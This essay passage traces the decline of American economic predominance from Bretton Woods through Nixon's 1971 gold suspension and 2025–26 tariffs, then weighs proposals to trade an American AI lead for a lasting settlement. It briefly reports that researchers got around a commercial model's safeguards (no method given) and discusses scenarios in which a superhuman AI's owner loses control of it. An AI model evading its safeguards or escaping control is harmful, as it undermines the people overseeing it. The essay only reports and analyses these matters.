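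### Where the output and the gold went

At market exchange rates, the American share of world output fell from about 40 per cent in 1960 to 36 per cent in 1970 and 25 per cent in 1980. Most of this decline came in the 1970s, when the dollar lost value and oil became much more expensive. Since then the share has risen and fallen without a clear trend, and in 2025 it was about 26 per cent.

The share of world output that the United States lost before 1973 went mostly to Japan, an ally. By Maddison's figures, Japan's share rose from 3 per cent in 1950 to nearly 8 per cent in 1973, while western Europe's stayed at about 26 per cent. Together with the United States, they produced around 56 per cent in both years. The group of states that might share the work of Kindleberger's single stabilizer, as Snidal had suggested, therefore kept its economic weight even as the American share fell.

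Meltzer (1991), in *U.S. Policy in the Bretton Woods Era*, counts stronger foreign economies among the major aims of early postwar American policy. He adds that American officials at first welcomed the loss of gold, because other countries needed reserves before they could make their currencies convertible. A falling American share was therefore partly a sign that the policy was working.

The American gold stock peaked in the late 1940s and early 1950s at just over 22,000 tonnes, according to a World Gold Council history. That was worth about $25 billion and made up three quarters of the world's monetary gold. The *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* shows the stock falling from $22.9 billion in 1957 to $17.8 billion in 1960, $13.8 billion in 1965 and $11.1 billion in 1970, when it was little more than a quarter of the world total.

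Between 1953 and 1967 continental western Europe gained about 13,800 tonnes of gold and the United States lost about 9,300. At least a third of Europe's gain must therefore have come from elsewhere, mainly from new mining.

### Triffin's dilemma

By 1959 the main western European currencies were convertible, and governments kept both gold and dollars in reserve to pay for imports in a bad year. The United States still exchanged those dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. That year the Belgian-American economist Robert Triffin told Congress that this arrangement could not last.

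An example with invented, round numbers shows why he thought so. Suppose the world's governments hold $40 billion of gold, half of it owned by the United States, and foreign governments also hold $10 billion in dollars. Trade grows by 5 per cent a year, and governments want their reserves to keep pace, but mining adds only 1.5 per cent a year to the gold. Dollars have to make up the difference. Other countries obtain them when the United States spends, lends and invests more abroad than it receives from abroad.

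After five years foreign governments would hold almost $21 billion in dollars against $20 billion of American gold, even if none of them had exchanged any for gold. The United States could no longer keep its promise to redeem them all in gold, and each government would have a reason to convert before the others. If Washington instead brought its payments into balance, reserves would grow by little more than 1 per cent a year, and governments would cut imports to protect them. Triffin feared that either course would end in a depression like the one in the 1930s. He wanted an international reserve currency similar to Keynes's bancor.

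The date when foreign claims overtook the gold depends on which claims one counts.

| Dollar claims counted | Year they matched American gold | American gold that year |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign claims on the United States | 1958 | $20.6 billion |
| Foreign governments' dollars, including deposits in banks outside the United States | 1962 | $16.1 billion |
| Foreign governments' dollars held in the United States | 1964 | $15.5 billion |
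| Reserves other than gold of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan | 1968 | $10.9 billion |

The first three dates come from Bordo and McCauley's *Triffin* (2017), and the last from Exante Data's *The end of Bretton Woods after fifty years* (2021). In 1966, according to the IMF's *Money Matters*, foreign governments and central banks held over $14 billion, and the United States had $13.2 billion in gold. American law required all but $3.2 billion of that gold to back money at home. If the foreign holders had converted a quarter of their dollars, they would have been owed more gold than the law left available. Congress abolished the requirement in 1968.

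Exante Data considers the collapse inevitable. Bordo and McCauley disagree, and their main evidence is Britain before the First World War. In 1900 the Bank of England held no more gold relative to foreign governments' sterling than the United States later held relative to their dollars. Yet sterling kept its gold link until 1914, because holders believed the Bank would put the link ahead of everything else. Bordo and McCauley think the United States could have earned similar trust if it had kept inflation low after 1965. Instead the Johnson administration paid for the Vietnam War and new social programmes while credit stayed easy.

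The United States could also have raised the price of gold. At $70 an ounce, its 1966 gold stock would have been worth $26.4 billion, nearly twice what foreign governments held in dollars. American officials refused, partly because the Soviet Union and South Africa mined so much gold that they would have made a large profit.

So the arithmetic did not make the system's collapse inevitable, and Triffin later admitted that he had badly underestimated how many dollars foreign central banks would accept. But the comparison with Britain is weak in one respect, as Bordo and McCauley acknowledge. The Bank of England could raise interest rates and let unemployment grow because many workers had no vote, a freedom no American president of the 1960s had.

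### Allies who kept their dollars

Foreign governments' dollar holdings exceeded the US gold stock in 1964, but the dollar's link to gold lasted another seven years because most of those governments chose not to convert their dollars. They had already begun helping to defend the link. In 1961 the United States and seven European countries formed the London Gold Pool, which sold gold from their combined reserves whenever the market price rose above $35 an ounce. Ghizoni explains in *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls* that the Federal Reserve also agreed to swap currencies with nine central banks, so that they could cover unwanted dollars without asking for gold. By the end of 1962 these agreements were worth up to $900 million.

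These governments had motives besides concern for the monetary system. The World Gold Council's history says that the US Treasury constantly pressed Japan not to buy gold, and in 1970 Japan had only 473 tonnes. In 1967 West Germany's central bank promised in writing not to convert its dollars, while Bonn and Washington were arguing over who should pay for the American troops in Germany. France, which had its own atomic bomb and withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, was the one large ally that openly exchanged dollars for gold. It also left the Gold Pool, which broke up in March 1968.

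The French example suggests that the alliance gave Washington a form of credit that Triffin's figures didn't include. It doesn't prove that dependence on American troops kept the other allies cooperative, because de Gaulle had his own reasons for disliking the dollar's privileges.

### The weekend at Camp David

At the end of the 1969–70 recession, American unemployment stood at 6 per cent and inflation at 5.4 per cent. High interest rates might have stopped the loss of gold, but they would have raised unemployment, and Nixon faced an election in 1972. From 13 to 15 August 1971 he met fifteen advisers at Camp David, the presidential retreat. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon was close to accepting the view of John Connally, the Treasury secretary, that they should "take the risk and take the heat" (Nixon Library, 1971). Nixon planned to call the suspension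 of the dollar's convertibility into gold temporary and to present it as a defence against speculators.

In his 1971 address, Nixon suspended the exchange of dollars for gold except on terms "in the best interests of the United States" ("The World and Japan" Database, 1971). He also froze wages and prices for 90 days and put an extra 10 per cent tax on imports, which he said was not directed against any other country. *Policymakers can learn from Nixon's 'dollar shock'* (Schenk, 2021) describes what he did as a threat of trade restrictions unless other governments adjusted their exchange rates to help American exporters.

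This was coercion, because Nixon took away access that allies already had and offered to restore it in return for a concession. The pressure worked, and in December, at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, Japan, West Germany and other countries agreed to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar. The United States raised the official price of gold to $38 an ounce and lifted the import tax. The new rates failed within fifteen months, and in March 1973 the main currencies began to float.

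The import tax strongly supports Schweller's argument that strong states can shed their commitments. A GATT working party found in September 1971 that the tax broke the agreement's rules, but Washington kept the tax until it had the exchange rates it wanted.

The gold promise had nevertheless affected American policy for a decade. Kennedy ruled out devaluation, and from 1963 Washington taxed Americans who bought foreign securities, to keep dollars at home. Bordo and McCauley think the Federal Reserve took some account of the balance of payments until 1965, though Meltzer finds little evidence that it did so systematically. Nixon dropped the promise when keeping it required more than the moderate sacrifices the United States had made until then.

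### What ended and what continued

*The end of Bretton Woods*, a working paper from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, describes Nixon's speech as the death of the system's exchange-rate element, but the rest of the postwar order fared better.

| Part of the order | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gold at $35 an ounce | Ended in August 1971 |
| Fixed exchange rates | Ended in March 1973; since 1978 IMF members have chosen their own arrangements |
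| IMF | No longer supervised fixed rates, but lent to governments in crisis; 191 members in 2025, with the American veto intact |
| GATT | Governments completed further rounds of talks in 1979 and 1994, then founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 |
| Atlantic alliance | Grew from 15 members in 1971 to 32 in 2024, when Sweden joined |
| United Nations | Grew from 132 members in 1971 to 193 |
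| Use of the dollar | Made up about 57 per cent of governments' disclosed foreign-currency reserves in 2025 |

The United States did not control all the postwar institutions that survived. In October 1971 the United Nations General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing despite American opposition, and the United States remained a member.

Floating exchange rates may even have helped to keep trade open, because a government whose currency can fall has less need to restrict imports when it runs short of dollars. *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?* (Russett, 1985) quotes the economists Hugh Patrick and Henry Rosovsky, who argued that flexible rates helped to maintain the liberal economy.

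### Cheaper to keep than to build

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known explanation of the order's survival in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that governments often fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain, because they don't know what the others will do and because each new bargain takes time and trust. An institution reduces both problems. Its rules define cheating, its staff collect the facts, and its regular meetings let a government trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. Smaller partners can keep such a body running even though a dominant state may be needed to set it up.

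Suppose an institution costs its members 60 to found and 2 a year to run, and they look ten years ahead. The total cost over that period is 80, so they will found it only if it is worth more than 8 a year to them. Once it exists, they will keep it as long as it is worth more than 2 a year. If its value falls from 10 a year to 5, they will keep it even though they would no longer choose to found it.

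The IMF fits this account well. It lost its main task in 1973, and governments could have closed it. But it had money, economists and an agreed voting system, so governments used it to lend to Britain in 1976 and to Latin American debtors in the 1980s. Keohane also observed that, although protection had increased, "trade wars have not taken place, despite economic distress".

His theory is less helpful on fixed exchange rates, which were also an existing arrangement with rules and regular meetings. The explanation that they had become too burdensome to keep comes only after the event. To predict which institutions will survive, one would have to measure their burdens and benefits beforehand, and nobody has found a reliable way to do that.

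Ikenberry goes further than Keohane and argues that an institutional bargain becomes harder to leave as it ages. Firms build factories on the assumption that tariffs will stay low, and armies come to depend on a common command. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) applies this argument to the alliances that outlived the Soviet threat.

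Departures from the postwar institutions have been rare. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and returned the next year. France left NATO's military command but never the treaty, and it rejoined the command in 2009. But both countries were much weaker than the United States, which abandoned the dollar's link to gold 27 years after Bretton Woods. Age did less to protect that link, which had become a burden to Washington, than to protect the arrangements Washington still found useful.

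### Whether American power had declined

Russett questioned whether there was a decline to explain. He distinguished a state's power base, such as its share of output, from its control over outcomes. By 1985 the American base had shrunk, but he thought American control had not, especially when security was counted as well as trade. He also rejected the idea that Washington had been supplying public goods at its own expense. He thought many of the benefits had gone particularly to the United States, and that the spread of American culture had helped it keep its influence.

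The British scholar Susan Strange made a stronger claim in *The Persistent myth of lost hegemony* (1987). She identified four structures within which states and companies operate: security, production, finance and knowledge. She concluded that the United States was dominant in all of them. In *The future of the American empire* (1988), she objected to measuring power by territory. A car that Ford builds in Cologne adds to German output, but an American company decides what to make there and what to do with the profits.

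The events of 1971 support Strange's argument on finance. If a smaller country had broken its promise to its creditors and taxed their exports in the same week, they would probably have withdrawn their money. Foreign governments went on accumulating dollars because no other currency had such large markets, and Japan and West Germany helped pay for the adjustment. Strange can therefore explain both why Nixon could break the rules and why the dollar kept its place afterwards.

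Helen Milner and Jack Snyder objected that Strange had not proved her case. According to a summary of her reply, *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (Strange, 1988), she answered that the evidence existed in principle but would be too difficult to collect. That answer is weak, because almost any outcome can be attributed to structural power if nobody can measure it. Her argument also explains the dollar better than the institutions, since a dominant state could have let the GATT lapse and bargained with each country separately.

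Keohane, Ikenberry, Russett and Strange all wrote about periods when Washington wanted to keep most of the order. Evidence from those periods makes it hard to distinguish between their arguments, because useful institutions and a powerful supporter would each have kept the order in place.

### Tariffs and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration tested the order in a different way. On 2 April 2025 he announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country, and up to 50 per cent for some countries. He suspended the higher rates a week later to allow time for bargaining. Customs duties rose from under 3 per cent of the value of American imports at the start of the year to about 10 per cent near its end. The tariffs exceeded the limits the United States had accepted in the GATT and the WTO.

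| American decision | Date |
|---|---|
| Ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) | January 2025, effective January 2026 |
| Announced withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency | July 2025, effective December 2026 |
| Ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention | January 2026 |
| Stayed in the IMF and the World Bank | Treasury statement of April 2025 |

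The United States had one vote among many in most of the bodies it left. It stayed in those where it had a veto, such as the IMF and the Security Council, and continued to use them. In November 2025 the Council adopted an American resolution on Gaza by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. From Schweller's argument that institutions bind only the weak, one would expect the United States to make roughly the same choice about which bodies to leave.

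Other governments' responses depended on how much they relied on the United States. China matched the American tariffs almost step for step and restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American car and arms manufacturers could not quickly buy elsewhere. In May 2025 Washington cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent. The European Union's market was similar in size to the American one, but in July the EU accepted a tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports and did not retaliate. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the agreement also concerned security and Ukraine. Japan, which also relied on American forces, accepted the same rate and promised to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States.

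These concessions fit Strange's view that the four kinds of power support one another. A trade war between two equal markets might have gone differently if one side had not also depended on the other for its defence.

Keohane's argument fits how other governments dealt with one another. Few of them copied the American tariffs. The WTO estimated in August 2025 that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods still took place on its standard terms, down from around 80 per cent. After Washington disabled the WTO's appeals court in 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges, the European Union and others set up a substitute that covered more than fifty members by 2025. In January 2026 the EU signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded talks on another with India.

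Bodies that relied on American money had more trouble, which suggests that an institution may be easy to maintain only while its richest member pays. The WHO's remaining members adopted an agreement on pandemics and voted to raise their dues by a fifth, but they still had to cut its budget by about a fifth. In January 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that unpaid contributions could lead to the UN's financial collapse.

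Ikenberry had expected democratic procedures to make American promises more reliable. Congress did little to stop Trump's tariffs, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law he had used for many of them did not authorise tariffs. He replaced those with a general tariff under a 1974 law. Congress had written that law after Nixon's import tax, and it limits such measures to 15 per cent and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days. The ruling gave foreign governments some protection, although the courts were enforcing American statutes rather than the GATT.

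Central banks have also been slowly reducing their exposure to Washington. Brookings' *How important are central bank holdings of gold* describes their recent demand for gold and a tendency to bring it home from the New York Federal Reserve's vaults. Governments can't easily pay for imports with gold, and no other currency is yet as convenient as the dollar, so they can hedge their reliance on the dollar more easily than they can end it.

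The Atlantic allies had even fewer alternatives. In June 2025 they promised to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of output by 2035, as Trump had demanded, although Spain said it could meet its military obligations with less. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, but withdrew the threat four days later, after talks with NATO's secretary-general. Denmark, which had been invited to join the alliance in 1949 partly because of Greenland's bases, remained a member because Europe could not yet defend itself as well without American forces.

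## The American lead in AI in 2026 and proposals to trade on it

American companies also lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and some officials and writers want Washington to use this lead to obtain a lasting settlement, as it used its wealth after 1945. China is the only close rival. The size of the lead again depends on what one measures.

| Measure | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
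| Most capable models | Ahead | 7 months behind on average (range 4 to 14) | 2023–25 |
| Share of known AI computing power | about 75% | about 15% | May 2025 |
| Computing power of new chips, Nvidia and Huawei | 100 | 4 | Forecast for 2026 |
| Private investment in AI | $286 billion | $12 billion | 2025 |
| Share of downloads of open models | about 16% | about 17% | Year to August 2025 |

### Months, chips and money

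The research institute Epoch AI made the first two estimates. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, put a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek had said three to six months. The American estimate is probably better, because some of the tests were secret and a developer could not prepare for them. But the Commerce Department runs the restrictions on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in the answer too. These estimates predate the models of late 2026 and leave out systems that companies have built but not released.

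Stanford University's AI Index suggests a smaller lead. In a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Users may see little difference on everyday questions even if one model is much better at long or difficult tasks.

The same lead in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose the length of the longest task AI systems can complete doubles every six months (an invented rate). A country seven months behind could then complete tasks a little under half as long as the leader's, and a country 24 months behind could complete tasks only a sixteenth as long.

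The gap is much wider in compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The policy paper *2028* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The forecast relies on the two companies' published plans. Epoch AI's figures on existing compute cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide what they have.

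Chinese companies also use American chips. They can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence, and they rent better chips abroad. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports export controls. The institute expects American chips to supply about 65 per cent of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that American share rented abroad. If Washington could stop all the renting, China would therefore lose roughly 30 per cent of its AI compute.

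The lead in chips is only partly American, however. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory.

The investment figures come from the AI Index and leave out Chinese state funds, so they overstate the gap between the two countries. The American lead in use abroad is the hardest to measure. Chinese companies often publish models that anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. A study by researchers at MIT and the software platform Hugging Face found that Chinese developers had narrowly overtaken American ones in downloads, but download counts leave out most of the American companies' paying customers.

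### Bostrom's two uses of a monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used the American atomic monopoly as a precedent in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked what the first group to build a vastly superhuman AI might do with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He described two ways the United States might have made its atomic monopoly permanent. It could have threatened to destroy any rival programme, and carried out the threat if necessary, or it could have used its bombs as a bargaining chip to obtain a strong world government with no vetoes and sole control of nuclear weapons.

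Bostrom also listed reasons people with such an advantage might not use it. They may doubt their strength, object on moral grounds, or refuse to risk everything on one move. He thought a superhuman AI with the same advantage might have fewer such reasons. He had no AI product to sell, and he was exploring what could happen more than recommending a policy.

### A larger lead and a coalition

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic says the American lead in models is "at least several months" and recommends that Washington try to lengthen it. Anthropic says the lead might grow to between 12 and 24 months, but Washington would have to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres and prevent Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

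Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It argues that a close contest would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. A longer lead, it says, would give Washington more influence over Beijing and more time to set rules with its allies. The paper does not say what Washington would offer Beijing in return. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain commercially if they fell further behind.

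In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a global coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny both to adversaries. They would also test dangerous models to common standards, defend one another and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would begin with countries that already agree on these aims, then admit others that met its standards. Amodei wants joining to become "more and more attractive" and staying out less so. For countries that now buy American chips, this combines inducement with coercion, because they could lose access to those chips if they stayed out.

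Amodei compares a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Three years is about five times the lead that Epoch AI measured. In late 2026, according to HK01, he urged Congress to pass several export-control measures, including one that would let Congress block chip licences and another that would press allies to adopt the same limits on chipmaking machines.

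The Trump administration has put more emphasis on sales. In July 2025 it announced a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, with government loans and diplomatic support. The main aim is to win customers before Chinese suppliers do, and the programme does not require buyers to join any wider settlement. Amodei objects to treating AI as an instrument of trade policy, although his company's paper supports the exports.

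The sales policy also conflicts with the restrictions. In November 2026 the Commerce Department required special licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it suspected that chips or computing power were reaching China through those countries. It made an exception for American companies.

### Sharing benefits or sharing control

Other proposals are more specific about what the United States would give. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, suggested that a group of states led by Washington regulate dangerous AI at home and share the benefits of safe AI with countries that accept similar rules. They would use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undermining those rules.

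Under an approach known as strategic benefit-sharing, the United States might offer other countries money, new medicines or monitored access to its best models in return for a promise not to build dangerous systems. Supporters distinguish this from sharing power, such as giving another government a vote on how Americans develop AI. Washington would give up little control by offering access to a model, because it can cut off that access at any time. But a government that had closed its own AI programme in return would then have no replacement, so it might insist on a share of power instead.

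The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He bases the project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, in which the United States at first held a 61 per cent share.

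Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy shares later. Members could not train large models outside the project without its permission.

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
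| For sale to other countries and companies | 23% |

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision it opposed. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to meet the voting threshold.

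Countries that stayed out but did not build their own large models would still receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

The plan assumes that Washington would accept these limits partly to share costs and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. MacAskill presents the plan as tentative and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has become more doubtful since first writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

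### Critics of the race

Many critics deny that a race exists or that anyone could win it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive for superhuman AI. He thought Beijing cared more about using AI in industry, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the history of earlier technologies to argue that spreading an invention through the economy matters more to national power than being first to make it. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

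*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the reasoning used to justify a race to superhuman AI also gives reasons not to race. If superhuman AI would give its owner overwhelming military power, a rival has reason to attack before the leader finishes building it. If such a system is also hard to control, the winner may lose control of it. The paper concludes that each country should prefer mutual restraint to a race, provided it can trust the other to hold back.

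Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values both sides holding back at 80, racing alone at 60, both sides racing at 40 and holding back alone at 10. It should hold back if it sees more than a 60 per cent chance that the other side will too. Inspections could provide that confidence. But if racing alone were worth 120, the country would race whatever it expected the other side to do. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on governments believing that even the winner would be in danger.

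Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would sabotage any attempt at an AI monopoly, but they still favoured keeping advanced chips from adversaries. Schmidt and Wang had business interests in the industry. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a November 2026 essay that people might not keep control of far more intelligent systems. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

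### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI". Neither side explained which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

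On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures.

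Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account says only that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. A rule on military decisions would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government has said what counts as a major action or how each could check the other's compliance.

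Washington does not seem to have traded its lead for these promises. Bessent said that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies must stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). In Shenzhen he also rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

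By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue had held its November round or the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a report on a German investors' website, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the expected subjects.

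## Where the comparison between 1945 and an AI lead holds and where it fails

Anyone who wants Washington to trade its AI lead for a lasting settlement must assume that other governments need American AI, or soon will, about as much as they needed American dollars and protection after 1945. This is partly true of America's allies but so far not of China.

### Intact rivals and quick substitutes

In 1945 Soviet output was less than a quarter of America's, and much of western Europe was short of coal and bread. No war has ruined America's present rivals. By IMF estimates, China's output is nearly two thirds of America's at market exchange rates, and exceeds it when both are valued at common prices, as Maddison did. China would be no poorer than before if it turned down an American offer.

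Britain accepted strict terms for its loan, even though its output had grown during the war, because only the United States could lend it enough dollars. A prosperous country could likewise come to depend on American AI if it had no other supplier.

Most countries now have another supplier. A French minister who refused American wheat in 1947 could not have found as much elsewhere. A minister who refuses the newest American AI model today can use one a few months older, and Chinese companies give some of theirs away. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that Anthropic's newest public model had found in an outside test. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to show that the findings were ordinary.

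A few months matter more in security than in most other uses. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, points out that European banks and hospitals need the most capable models to find holes in their software before attackers do. An older model is a poor substitute if attackers have a newer one.

American economic predominance also faded over decades, so a government in 1947 had little to gain by holding out for better terms. With AI, a government that waits a year may no longer have to give anything in return for roughly what Washington offers now. But a short lead can last if both sides keep advancing. Chinese developers progressed quickly between 2023 and 2025 and still remained several months behind American ones.

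### How much growth a lead could buy

The main reply to these objections is that AI could speed up growth so much that the leader ends up further ahead than the United States was in 1945. How far ahead depends on how soon others follow. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size that normally grow by 4 per cent a year. AI then raises one country's growth, and the other grows just as fast once it has equally good AI. The table shows how many times larger the leader's economy would be at that point.

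| Rival's delay | Leader grows 20% a year | Leader's output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 26 |

In 1945 the American economy was 4.3 times the size of the Soviet one. If a rival trailed the leader in AI by seven months, the gap between their economies would be that large only if the leader's output grew nearly thirteenfold in a year. At 20 per cent annual growth, the rival would have to trail by about ten years.

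The argument from growth therefore holds only if growth is very fast and a rival cannot catch up. Control of chips might keep a rival behind, because a country with an equally good model but far fewer chips could run fewer copies of it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a leader could pull away gradually. Other governments would see the gap widening and could spy on the leader's data centres or attack them before the gap became decisive. Gradual gains would also tend to spread across borders.

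### Nuclear weapons and uncertain benefits

Until 1949 no country could answer an American atomic attack with nuclear weapons of its own, but China now can. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large AI lead would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random or disconnect its systems from networks. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power.

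If Fearon is right, nobody can impose a settlement on China as the Allies did on Germany and Japan. His argument matters less to the rest of the comparison, because the United States won few concessions from its atomic monopoly even while it lasted. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly fears losing its deterrent might still attack first.

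The benefits of AI are also harder to judge than those of a shipload of grain were in 1947. A government offered access to a powerful model cannot know how much growth it will bring, or whether someone will use it to attack the country's hospitals. The supplier has to worry about misuse too, and may hold back the models that others want most.

But shared danger can also be a reason to cooperate. Ding (2024) notes in *Keep your enemies safer* that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War. Washington could offer Beijing methods for preventing AI accidents without first settling their larger rivalry, though some of those methods might also help China build better systems.

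### The order of 12 June 2026

In 1945 the US Treasury owned the country's gold reserves and the army held its atomic bombs. Companies own today's most capable AI models, so a president who promises them to an ally is promising something the government does not own. But a government can control private property, as the US government did in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered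 even its own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An American official confirmed to reporters that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations says the cause of the order is hotly debated. Some blame Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, and others blame its quarrel with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

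The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

Other companies came under similar pressure. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that officials were choosing who could use new models. The White House denied that it approved companies' releases. By mid-October the administration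 had not published its framework for new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stopped companies from sharing these models with foreign governments.

Private ownership therefore does little to stop the US government from withholding AI from other countries, but promising to supply it is harder. Export-control law let the Commerce Department act against foreign users within hours, though Christakis finds no equally clear power to stop Americans from using a model at home. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence-related orders first, but that power is far from enough to guarantee a foreign hospital its software for ten years.

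### What allies could learn from it

Many European politicians called the shutdown order a "kill switch". Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity that somebody else can turn off. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

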